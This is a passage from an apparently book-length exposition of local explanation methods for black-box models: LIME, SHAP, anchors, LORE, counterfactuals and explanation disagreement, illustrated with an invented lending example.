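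In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested the same weakness on data whose structure they knew. A tree used three of the eight features to split the cases into six leaves, and each leaf had a different linear rule, based on three features, that set the label. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each leaf. In three of the leaves, the features the tree used for splitting displaced the locally important ones in LIME's explanations. For one of these cases, they then drew the perturbations from a range ten times smaller, and LIME recovered the right local features.

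Whether LIME made a mistake here is debatable. The splitting features decide which rule applies, so a reader who asks why a case fell under its rule would want to see them. But someone who asks what a small change would do needs the local features, and LIME's output doesn't indicate which question it answers.

### Different runs, different reasons

When there are too many possible inputs to query them all, LIME queries a random sample, so a second run may list different features. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because the kernel gives distant samples less weight. But Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same case chose different features in their artificial data.

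LIME gave mixed results on real data. In one test, a classifier learned to tell messages about electronics from messages about cryptography and was right 92% of the time. For one message, LIME kept choosing the same relevant words, including "crypto". For another, the words it chose were mostly uninformative. In a second test, a random forest learned to imitate the COMPAS risk categories. Across 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race and age.

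Zhang and colleagues are too generous in calling the COMPAS explanations trustworthy because they hardly varied. The lender's equal-weight surrogate never varies, yet it gives the applicant with no risk factors the wrong reasons. A stable explanation of the forest that imitates COMPAS also reveals little about COMPAS itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that COMPAS probably uses demographic features, but their forest could have used race to reproduce scores that were computed without it. Rudin raised the same objection to ProPublica's linear model.

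More samples do reduce the variation between runs. In the linear setting of *Explaining the Explainer*, the gap between the weights from one run and their long-run values shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many queries. *GLIME* (2023) gives a guarantee for any black box when LIME samples the lists of zeros and ones uniformly. The number of samples that it requires grows with

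d⁵ × 2^(4d) × exp(4/σ²)

where *d* is the number of components. Each extra component multiplies the requirement by more than 16. The last factor is about 55 when σ is 1 and about 9 million when σ is 0.5. This many samples is enough for stable weights, but fewer may do, and in practice people use a few thousand. Still, the formula explains why narrowing the kernel is risky. A narrow kernel makes the explanation more local, but it also leaves fewer samples with any real weight, so the explanation varies more from run to run.

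### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to keep LIME and tune the width. Laugel and colleagues tried this on four real data sets, choosing the best reduced width for each, and measured how well the surrogate separated the black box's classes in a small sphere around each case. The average AUC rose only from 0.67 to 0.70 on credit-card default data, and fell from 0.85 to 0.83 on tennis results.

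Their own method instead searches outward from the case in growing spheres until it finds the nearest input that the black box classifies differently. It then draws perturbations evenly around that input and fits the surrogate to them. The AUC rose to 0.85 on the credit data and 0.98 on the tennis data. Part of this advantage arises because AUC measures how well a surrogate separates classes, which theirs is trained to do, whereas LIME fits probabilities. The search also takes extra queries, and the user still has to choose a radius. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, add that one point on the boundary may not be enough if the boundary passes near the case in several directions.

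Another approach is to show the user how the explanation varies. Poyiadzi and colleagues sampled from spheres of different sizes, fitting 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points. They then plotted the average weights with their spread. One feature's weight changed from negative to positive as the radius grew. Such a plot shows the user that the sign depends on the neighbourhood, which a single run of LIME would not reveal. But it takes 100,000 queries for every radius, and the user has to interpret a curve instead of a number.

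In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) change both the sample and the surrogate. They pick a random direction from the case, then draw a distance along it with probabilities that follow the kernel, so that no samples are wasted far from the case. They then fit a spline, which is a sum of hinge functions, to these samples. A hinge function is zero on one side of a chosen value and rises in a straight line on the other, so the spline can bend, unlike a linear model.

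They compared the spline with LIME and with LEMON, a 2023 method that samples in the same way as the spline method but fits a linear surrogate. They used five data sets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. They scored each surrogate on 50,000 new samples near the case by its root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between surrogate and black box. On average, the spline's error was 32% lower than LEMON's and 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON's error was already 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement over LIME came from better sampling and the rest from the spline. LEMON did better than the spline in a few settings. For a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, LEMON's error at the default width was 0.228, against 0.287 for the spline.

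The spline takes more computation to fit. Shrestha and colleagues say it is about as readable as a linear model, but they measured only its error, and turning a spline into feature weights is not straightforward. They treat each hinge's coefficient as its contribution, then combine the hinges that involve the same feature. A straight line with slope 2 can consist of two hinges with coefficients 2 and −2, one on each side of the point where they meet. If "combine" means adding the coefficients, the feature's weight would be zero.

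Amoukou and Brunel explain groups of cases instead of using a separate neighbourhood for each one. Their method measures how much worse the predictions get when a model is trained without each feature, groups the cases for which the same features matter, and gives every member of a group the group's average importances. They designed it for models that switch between formulas, where they found that LIME gives weight to features that the formula for a given case does not use. On a California data set it took about as long as LIME in total, 33.6 seconds against 34.7, but nearly all of its time went on training, which happens only once. Training needs a data set and a new model for each omitted feature, so someone who can only query the black box has more work to do first. If a case is grouped with cases that follow a different formula, its explanation will partly reflect that formula. Two people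 in the same group also receive the same reasons, which a regulator may value but which is less helpful to an applicant who asks about her own case.

None of these remedies determines which neighbourhood is right. Poyiadzi and colleagues compared six methods that fit local surrogates and found no agreement on what "local" means. One replaces random features with values from other records, and another uses a genetic algorithm to search for inputs on both sides of the boundary. For one person in a census data set, LIME and a method based on Shapley values gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend deciding first what the user needs to know. In the lender's case, that would decide which kernel to use, because an applicant who can change only one thing about her situation needs the narrow one.

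### Measures of local fidelity

Researchers now often report the surrogate's fidelity, as Ribeiro and colleagues proposed. For example, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, averages LIME's R² over all test cases and repeats each explanation ten times to see how much the weights vary. The paper interprets a high R² as showing that the weights represent the model's local behaviour well.

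R² can rank two surrogates on the same neighbourhood, but it is a poor guide to choosing the neighbourhood. In the lender example, R² for the applicant with no risk factors is 0.71 with equal weights and 0.61 at the default width, yet the default weights are closer to the correct ones. R² compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the black box's outputs, and the narrower neighbourhood has less variation to reproduce. The RMSE improves slightly, from 0.15 to 0.14.

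Counting correct decisions has a different weakness. All three surrogates for the refused applicant put all eight kinds of applicant on the right side of the lender's threshold of 0.5, so they all get a perfect score, even though one gives missed payments twice the weight that another does.

Fidelity also depends on where the evaluator measures it. Laugel and colleagues score every surrogate on new points in a sphere around the case, whatever sample it learned from, so a method cannot score well just because its own neighbourhood is easy to fit. On the crescents, LIME's fidelity was clearly worse in small spheres than in large ones, the reverse of what a local method should achieve. The evaluator still has to choose the size of the sphere, and one that is too small may not reach the boundary.

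A more direct test is to explain a model when it is already known which inputs it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words for any one review. They then used LIME to pick ten words for each review and counted how many of the words the model had actually used were among them. On average LIME recovered over 90%, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the trees, where removing one word often has no effect.

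This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features, at least with 15,000 perturbations per review and settings tuned by cross-validation. But the test did not check the weights or penalise wrong words. If a model used only four words for a review, LIME could list those four plus six irrelevant ones and still score 100%.

In a second test, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a quarter of the features at random as untrustworthy and recorded which predictions would change without them. A simulated user tried to identify those predictions from the explanations alone, by subtracting the weights of the untrustworthy features. LIME did better than three other methods on every black box they tried. This test does depend on the weights, and it removes several features at once, so it comes closer to measuring whether the surrogate behaves like the black box.

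### The blame problem

When the black box is too complicated to read, evaluators have to test explanations indirectly. A common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes much. If it doesn't, the explanation may be wrong, or the black box may be responding strangely to an input with pieces missing. Evaluators can't tell which from the test alone, a difficulty that Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

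Akhavan Rahnama gives the example of a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Suppose LIME gives high weights to the patches that show the bird's body. If an evaluator removes those patches and the network still recognises a bird, the evaluator concludes that LIME's explanation is wrong. Akhavan Rahnama faults the network instead, which he considers an inaccurate test of the explanation. That doesn't quite follow, since an explanation should describe the network as it is, and a network that recognises birds without their bodies may really not depend on them. His argument is stronger if the altered photograph is unlike anything in the network's training data, because the network's output may then have little to do with how it classified the original.

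The problem is clearer in tests of stability. *ABLE* (2025) calls for explanations that change little in response to a new sampling seed or a little noise in the input. Changing the seed leaves the black box and the case as they were, so any variation comes from the explainer. But when the input changes, the black box may treat the two inputs differently, and the correct explanation may then change too. The correct single-change weights for the applicant with no risk factors are 0, 0 and 0.2. For someone who differs from her only in having missed payments, they are 0, 0.6 and 0.2, because a short tenure would now raise the risk. A stability test that compared these two applicants would penalise an explainer that got both sets of weights right.

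Akhavan Rahnama finds the same difficulty in several other tests. Some researchers generate artificial data from a known formula, train a model on them, and check whether the explanations match the formula, but the model may have learned something else. Others scramble a network's internal weights and expect the explanations to change. He argues that networks can extract real patterns even from random labels, so a scrambled network may still work in much the same way. Still others test whether people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, but people may fail because they understand the task poorly.

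A low R² is similarly ambiguous, since it may mean that LIME sampled badly or that no linear model could fit better. For the lender with equal weights, 0.71 is the highest R² any linear surrogate can achieve, so neither more samples nor a better fitting procedure would raise it.

According to Akhavan Rahnama, only tests on readable models avoid the blame problem, because the evaluator can take the right answer from the model itself. In logistic regression, for example, the logarithm of the odds is a sum of terms, each a feature's weight multiplied by its value in the case being explained. Each term is that feature's contribution, so any mismatch is an error in the explainer. But evaluators have to work out the right answer separately for each type of model, and an explainer that succeeds on readable models, as LIME did in its 90% result, may still fail on a neural network, where people need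 it.

An evaluator who knows the correct weights must still decide what counts as close to them. The refused applicant's correct single-change weights are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and the equal-weight surrogate gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Both sets put the factors in the same order, so comparing rankings reveals no error. Their cosine similarity, which depends only on the proportions between the weights, is 0.98 out of a possible 1. Comparing the weights directly shows that the surrogate halves the effect of the two factors that led to her refusal.

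## Weights, rules and counterfactuals

LIME explains a decision by giving each feature a weight. Other methods divide the output among the features, give a rule that covers the case, or describe a change that would have reversed the decision. Each form describes something different about the inputs around the case, so two explanations of the same decision can seem contradictory even when both are correct.

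### Shapley values

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a team's winnings among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to predictions in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed it into a family of methods called SHAP. Let *N* be the set of all *n* features, and let v(S) be the black box's output when only the features in the set *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

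φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value of feature *i* is the average change in the model's output when feature *i* is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

Suppose the starting point for the refused applicant is someone with none of the three risk factors, whose risk is 0.1. Revealing her missed payments adds 0.6 if her short tenure is already known and nothing otherwise. Tenure comes before missed payments in half the orders, so the Shapley value of missed payments is 0.3. Short tenure also gets 0.3, and the lack of savings gets 0.2. The three values add up to 0.8, the gap between 0.1 and her risk of 0.9. Shapley values always add up to the gap between v(∅) and v(N), a property that game theorists call efficiency and Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

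The equal-weight LIME surrogate gave the same three weights but put her risk 0.15 too low. Efficiency rules out that error, but she still can't use the values to predict what would happen if she changed something. If she subtracts 0.3 for her missed payments, she gets a risk of 0.6 and expects another refusal, whereas the lender would compute 0.3 and approve her.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only weights that combine local accuracy with two further conditions. One is that an absent feature gets zero. The other is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its value must not fall. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and gives each perturbation that keeps *k* of the *n* components the weight

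(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* components from *n*. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *n*, which forces the surrogate to match the black box at the starting point and at the case. Unlike LIME's kernel, it is symmetrical in between, so a perturbation that keeps one component counts as much as one that removes one. Shapley values are local only in that they explain one output, and they describe the route to the case from somewhere else.

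### What it means not to know a feature

The proof of uniqueness applies only once someone has defined v(S), and a black box usually can't run with features missing. One solution is to fill them in from a fixed baseline, as above. Another is to average over the data, in one of two ways:

marginal: v(S) = E[ b(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ b(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Marginal averaging draws values for the unknown features from the whole population, while conditional averaging draws them only from people who share the known values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional average, then approximate it with the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent.

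The two differ when features are correlated. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants rent or own their homes, although its formula ignores the answer, and that the refused applicant rents. Suppose too that all renters lack savings, all owners have them, and the factors are otherwise independent and equally common.

| Starting point | Starting risk | Missed payments | Short job tenure | No savings | Renting |
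|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no risk factors | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Marginal average | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Conditional average | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Conditional averaging gives renting half the credit for savings, because learning that someone rents is equivalent to learning that she has no savings. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over whether such indirect influence should count. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues that it should not, because marginal averaging corresponds to intervening on the inputs, while conditional averaging presents mere correlations as causal effects. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) holds that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the application.

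For the refused applicant, the causal argument is the better one, since buying a house would not change her risk. An auditor might still want the conditional values to learn whether the lender's scores are correlated with renting, but could not determine from them whether the formula uses renting. Rudin found the same gap in ProPublica's argument about race. Marginal averaging also has a drawback, because it queries the black box about renters with savings, and this population has none.

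### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the features it leaves out. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, designed it because users of LIME could not tell which other cases an explanation applied to. Let *z* be a perturbation drawn at random from some distribution *D*. For a rule *A* that the case *x* satisfies,

precision(A) = P( b(z) = b(x), given that z satisfies A )

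coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Among anchors, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage. If *D* makes all eight kinds of applicant equally likely, the possible rules for the refused applicant are these:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 25% | 100% |
| Missed payments | 50% | 50% |
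| Short job tenure | 50% | 50% |
| No savings | 25% | 50% |
| Missed payments and no savings | 50% | 25% |
| Short job tenure and no savings | 50% | 25% |
| Missed payments and short job tenure | 100% | 25% |
| All three | 100% | 12.5% |

The best anchor is therefore "missed payments and short job tenure". It applies to a quarter of the profiles and always gives refusal.

With more features, there are too many rules to list, and finding out how precise they are requires querying the black box. The search starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time, trying at each step to find the most precise candidates with as few queries as possible. The program keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It repeatedly samples the current leader and the rival with the highest upper limit, and stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than a small tolerance above the leader's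 lower limit. To avoid committing to a bad first condition, it carries ten candidates forward instead of one. It drops any candidate with less coverage than the best anchor so far, since adding conditions can't increase coverage. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), which studies anchors for text, the default software simply looks for the shortest rule. Short rules tend to cover more, but a rule with one rare condition can cover less than a rule with two common ones.

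Precision depends on *D* as much as on the black box. If 96% of the lender's applicants had short job tenures, regardless of their other features, "missed payments" alone would have a precision of 96% and count as an anchor. An applicant with missed payments and a long tenure would then read that missed payments lead to refusal, although the lender approves people like her.

In a user study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course predicted a model's outputs on new cases, and could also answer "I don't know". On census data about incomes, students who had seen one anchor got all their predictions right, compared with 68% for those who had seen one LIME explanation. The anchor group made predictions on only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group, and took less than half as long over each. But on data about released prisoners, students got about 98% of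 their predictions right after one explanation of either kind, and after two explanations on the income data, the LIME group did slightly better, with 90% right compared with 87%. The students using anchors were quicker throughout, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors work badly near a decision boundary. For one man whom the model gave a 57% chance of a high income, the anchor needed nine of a possible twelve conditions, including his age range, race and occupation. A reader can learn little from such a rule except that the decision was close. Two anchors for opposite decisions can also cover the same case, because each allows some exceptions.

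### A rule with its counter-rules

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, which uses a small decision tree to produce one rule for the decision and a set of counter-rules for the opposite decision. The counter-rules show what would have got the refused applicant her loan, which an anchor doesn't show.

LORE first generates about 1,000 neighbours of the case, half of which get the same decision from the black box and half the opposite one. It does this with a genetic algorithm, which starts from copies of the case. In each of ten generations, the algorithm keeps the fittest records, swaps some values between pairs of them, and replaces other values at random. When it is looking for opposite decisions, the fitness of a record *z* is

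fitness(z) = [b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. So the fittest records are close to the case but not identical to it, and they fall on the other side of the decision boundary. A second run uses b(z) = b(x) to find neighbours with the same decision. The resulting sample is dense around the boundary, where LIME's sample may be sparse.

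LORE then trains a decision tree on the neighbours. The path that the case follows through the tree is the rule. The counter-rules are the paths to the opposite decision on which the case fails the fewest conditions. In one example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan under the rule "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900". Four paths lead to approval. He fails two conditions on two of them and one condition on each of the other two. LORE returns the paths with one failed condition, where he would need either an income above 900 or a different job.

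For the invented lender, a tree that tests missed payments and then job tenure reproduces every decision. Its rule for the refused applicant is "missed payments and short tenure, so refuse". The two counter-rules are "no missed payments, so approve" and "missed payments but long tenure, so approve". She fails one condition of each. None of the three rules includes savings.

However, LORE might not find this tree. The refused applicant's three fittest neighbours each differ from her in one answer. The lender refuses one of them, who has savings, and approves the other two, who have none. A tree trained only on these three could classify them all correctly by splitting on savings, but it would then approve the refused applicant, who has no savings either. Other records that remain in the sample may prevent this, but the fitness function penalises copies of the applicant's own record.

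Guidotti and colleagues test for such failures by checking whether the tree agrees with the black box on the case it is meant to explain. They agreed in 94% of cases in the COMPAS data and about 93% in the German credit data. A single tree for the whole COMPAS test set agreed in 90% of cases and had an average depth of 12, compared with 4.7 for LORE's trees. The local trees were therefore simpler and somewhat more faithful, but for about one case in fifteen they gave reasons for a decision the black box had not made. The counter-rules also describe the tree, so somebody should submit the changed application to the black box before an applicant acts on one.

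### The nearest change and some change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, dispense with the surrogate. Their explanations have the form "your income was £30,000, and if it had been £45,000 you would have got the loan". They propose them mainly for people affected by decisions, including those who want to contest one. To find the altered input x′, a program solves

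argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ × (b(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here y′ is the desired output and *d* measures how far x′ is from the real case. The program finds the best x′ for a moderate λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. It can get stuck at a solution that is only better than those nearby, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points.

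Everything depends on the distance. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year results from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and asked what would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one weak student needed a grade average of 8.4, more than twice the usual maximum. Exam scores vary over a much wider range than grades, so the program had treated a change of one point as equally large in both. Wachter and colleagues recommend instead

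d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature *k* from its median. This distance also favours changing few features. The same student now needed only a higher exam score, 34.9 instead of 18.3. (The formula breaks down for a yes-or-no feature on which most people give the same answer, because its MAD is zero.)

The nearest changes that would get the refused applicant approved are removing her missed payments and lengthening her job tenure, which are equally near. Either one alone lowers her risk to 0.3, so the program finds them if the target y′ is 0.3. If y′ is 0.1, it recommends two changes, one of which is gaining savings. If y′ is 0.5, the lender's threshold, a risk of 0.3 is as far from the target as the 0.7 she would get with savings alone, so the program could recommend savings and she would be refused again. The program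 therefore also has to check that a change reverses the decision, because the squared gap between scores does not show whether it does.

"With savings and no missed payments, you would have got the loan" is also true, but it describes a change that works, not necessarily the smallest one. The applicant may take it to mean that she needs savings. A single query can check such a statement, because it concerns only one altered input. Calling a change the nearest implies that no smaller change would have worked, and checking that may take a great many queries. Even the nearest change does not show how the model treats other nearby inputs. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual alters someone's race, the decision depended on race, but that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of it.

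The nearest change may not be useful, either. The refused applicant can't undo her missed payments, but she can stay in her job. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. Their method holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out the savings she might build up by staying in her job.

### The disagreement problem

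Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies to find out how often explanations of the same prediction conflict in practice. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on one prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the sizes of the weights, and instead compared which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their weights.

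Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to hold the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order any features the user selects.

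Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP, the regression version of SHAP, use only the model's outputs. The other four use a network's gradient. Vanilla Gradient reports the gradient, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the case. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient for each feature by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the case and multiplies it by the difference between the two. They applied the methods to models of COMPAS scores, German credit records, news articles and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilised, so most of the disagreement they found was not random noise.

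For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven, and stronger still on news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

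Some of these measures need to be compared with chance. Krishna and colleagues looked at the top five of the seven COMPAS features, and any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. The feature agreement they report is somewhat higher than that, which is weak evidence that the methods agree.

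They next showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient×Input in only 7% of those that involved it. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary choices or none, comes from these fourteen people.

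Choosing an explanation by intuition is the worst of these habits. People use explanations partly to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and someone who always prefers the explanation they expect will miss the problem.

### Errors and different questions

The pattern among the gradient methods suggests that much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things rather than from error. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures slopes, or the effect of a small change in a feature, while the second measures contributions, which also depend on the feature's value.

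Explanations of the lender's decisions can differ widely and still all be correct. Suppose an approved applicant has missed payments, a long job tenure and no savings. A short tenure would raise her risk by 0.6, so a method that reports the effect of single changes gives "short job tenure" a weight of 0.6, the largest of the three factors. Her Shapley value for tenure, with marginal averaging, is −0.225, because her long tenure brought her risk below the average. That value is 0 when measured from the baseline with no risk factors, because she and the baseline both have long tenures. By the standards of Krishna's data scientists, these three answers conflict in sign and in rank.

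*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that disagreement is informative only when the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a distribution of perturbations. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, so disagreement is expected. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and treat interactions between features, and looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. It notes that dependence between features can cause disagreement even without interactions, as it did with renting in the lender example. The same method can also give different explanations depending on its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from radar images, stresses the effect of the choice of baseline and the way parts of an image are hidden.

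*Local Additive Feature Attribution* is too strict about what is informative, though. If someone knows what each method computes, a difference between the results can reveal something about the black box. Removing the refused applicant's missed payments lowers her risk by 0.6, but their Shapley value from the no-risk baseline is 0.3. The two figures would be equal if the factors' effects added up, so the gap shows that missed payments interact with at least one other factor. *XALIGN* (2026) also treats disagreement as informative, and presents a visual tool for comparing rules with weights for the same model.

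It isn't always possible to tell which kind of disagreement one is looking at. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME when a model received age in coarse bands instead of exact years. The change in SHAP's value for age correlated with the change in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76, but for LIME the correlation was only about 0.10. Efficiency may explain this, because SHAP has to distribute any change in the output among the features, whereas LIME can absorb it in the intercept. But LIME was also fitting a straight line to a stepped function, and its weights varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's, which could have hidden a real effect. The study could not separate these three explanations, and if either of the last two is right, LIME's apparent stability is an artefact.

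A user can test explanations by restating each as a prediction about specific inputs and then querying the black box. Two such predictions are "Without the missed payments her risk would be 0.3" and "everyone with missed payments and a short tenure gets a refusal". If two explanations predict different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. If they never do, they answer different questions, and the user has to decide which one she asked. Shapley values are harder to test because they predict an average over many queries. Krishna and colleagues could compute them exactly for the seven COMPAS features, which have 128 combinations, but 20 features have more than a million.

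*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. This may spare users some confusion, but it changes the system they wanted to understand, and the methods can still agree on a misleading or uninformative answer. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that even correct Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals can be uninformative about complex models.

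Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 data sets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models' top three features differed in at least one place, and in 8% they had no features in common. In census data, sex was sometimes among the top three for a logistic regression but not for an ensemble of trees that made the same prediction. Both explanations may be accurate. Two lenders can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, so an audit may flag one lender and pass the other.

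## One method for tables, text and images

The refused applicant's record is a short row of yes-or-no answers, so a program can perturb it by changing an answer. Other inputs are harder to change in a way that means something to a person. A classifier receives a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels as 196,608 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and a person would learn little from the weight of any one of them.

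Guidotti and colleagues nevertheless infer that people can use agnostic methods for "diversified data types" because such methods can explain any black box. This doesn't follow, because a method that can query any image classifier in the same way still has to specify which parts of an image to change and what to change them to. GoldenEye, an agnostic method in the same survey, shuffles values among the records of a table. It has no obvious use for photographs, where a pixel in the same position may show a dog's ear in one picture and sky in the next. Guidotti and colleagues also found no work on explaining models of anything other than tables, text and images, although in 2018 an agnostic method could have queried such models as easily as any others.

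A method that queries the black box can therefore work with any model without working with every type of data. For each type of data, it also needs an interpretable representation and a way to turn that representation back into an input that the black box can accept. Guidotti and colleagues come close to making this point elsewhere in the survey, where they note that predictive models need text and images as vectors, which people find harder to read than the originals.

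### The way back to a real input

LIME perturbs the list of components *x′*, but the black box can't read such a list, so LIME has to turn each perturbed list *z′* into a real input *z*. If *h* is this mapping back, then z = h(z′) and h(x′) = x, and LIME looks for a surrogate *g* such that

g(z′) ≈ b(h(z′))

for lists near *x′*. The surrogate imitates the black box and the mapping back together. A different choice of *h* can therefore change the explanation even though the black box and the case stay the same.

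The components can differ from the features that the black box uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a random forest on product reviews after replacing each review with the average of its words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The numbers in that average mean nothing to a reader. But deleting a word from the review changes the average, so LIME could still explain the forest's predictions in terms of individual words.

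Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, compare the usual representations for text, images and tables, which SHAP uses as well as LIME:

| Data | Component | Meaning of "absent" | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A word or group of words | The text lacks the word | Delete the word and keep the others in order |
| Image | A patch of similar pixels | A plain colour hides the patch | Paint over the patch and leave the other pixels alone |
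| Table | A range of values, or one category | The value lies in some other range or category | Pick another range or category at random, then a value within it |

A perturbed list always maps back to the same text or image, as long as the program stores the original and keeps its settings fixed, but it can map back to many different tabular records.

### A sentence with five components

Take the sentence "The food was not bad" and an invented program that estimates the probability that a restaurant review is positive. Splitting the sentence at the spaces gives five components, so *x′* is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and there are 32 possible versions. Suppose that only "not" and "bad" affect the program. Then four versions show everything it does:

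| Perturbed list | Sentence | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | The food was not bad | 0.7 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | The food was bad | 0.1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | The food was not | 0.4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | The food was | 0.5 |

If all 32 versions count equally, the fitted surrogate gives "not" a weight of 0.25 and "bad" a weight of −0.05. A reader would conclude that "bad" counted slightly against the review. But deleting "bad" from the full sentence lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.4, because the word is part of a compliment there.

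Sokol and Flach point out that single words are a naive choice of component, since the surrogate then ignores their order and any effect they have together. They suggest grouping neighbouring words. If "not bad" is one component, its weight is 0.2, the intercept is 0.5, and the surrogate matches the program exactly on every version of the text that the method can now produce. But "The food was bad" is no longer among them, so the explanation can't show that "not" reversed the verdict. The two choices of components let people ask different questions, so neither is wrong, but whoever writes the software usually chooses before knowing which questions people will ask.

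Converting the simplified representation back into an input is easier for text than for tables or images. Most text classifiers accept sentences of any length, so a word can actually be removed. Sokol and Flach attribute this to the classifiers rather than to the representation. A text classifier that required exactly five words would need a filler for the gap. The shortened sentence may still be odd. Few reviewers write "The food was not", so the classifier's output for it may have little to do with how it classifies ordinary reviews. Some newer methods use a language model to write fluent variants instead.

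### The guitar and its patches

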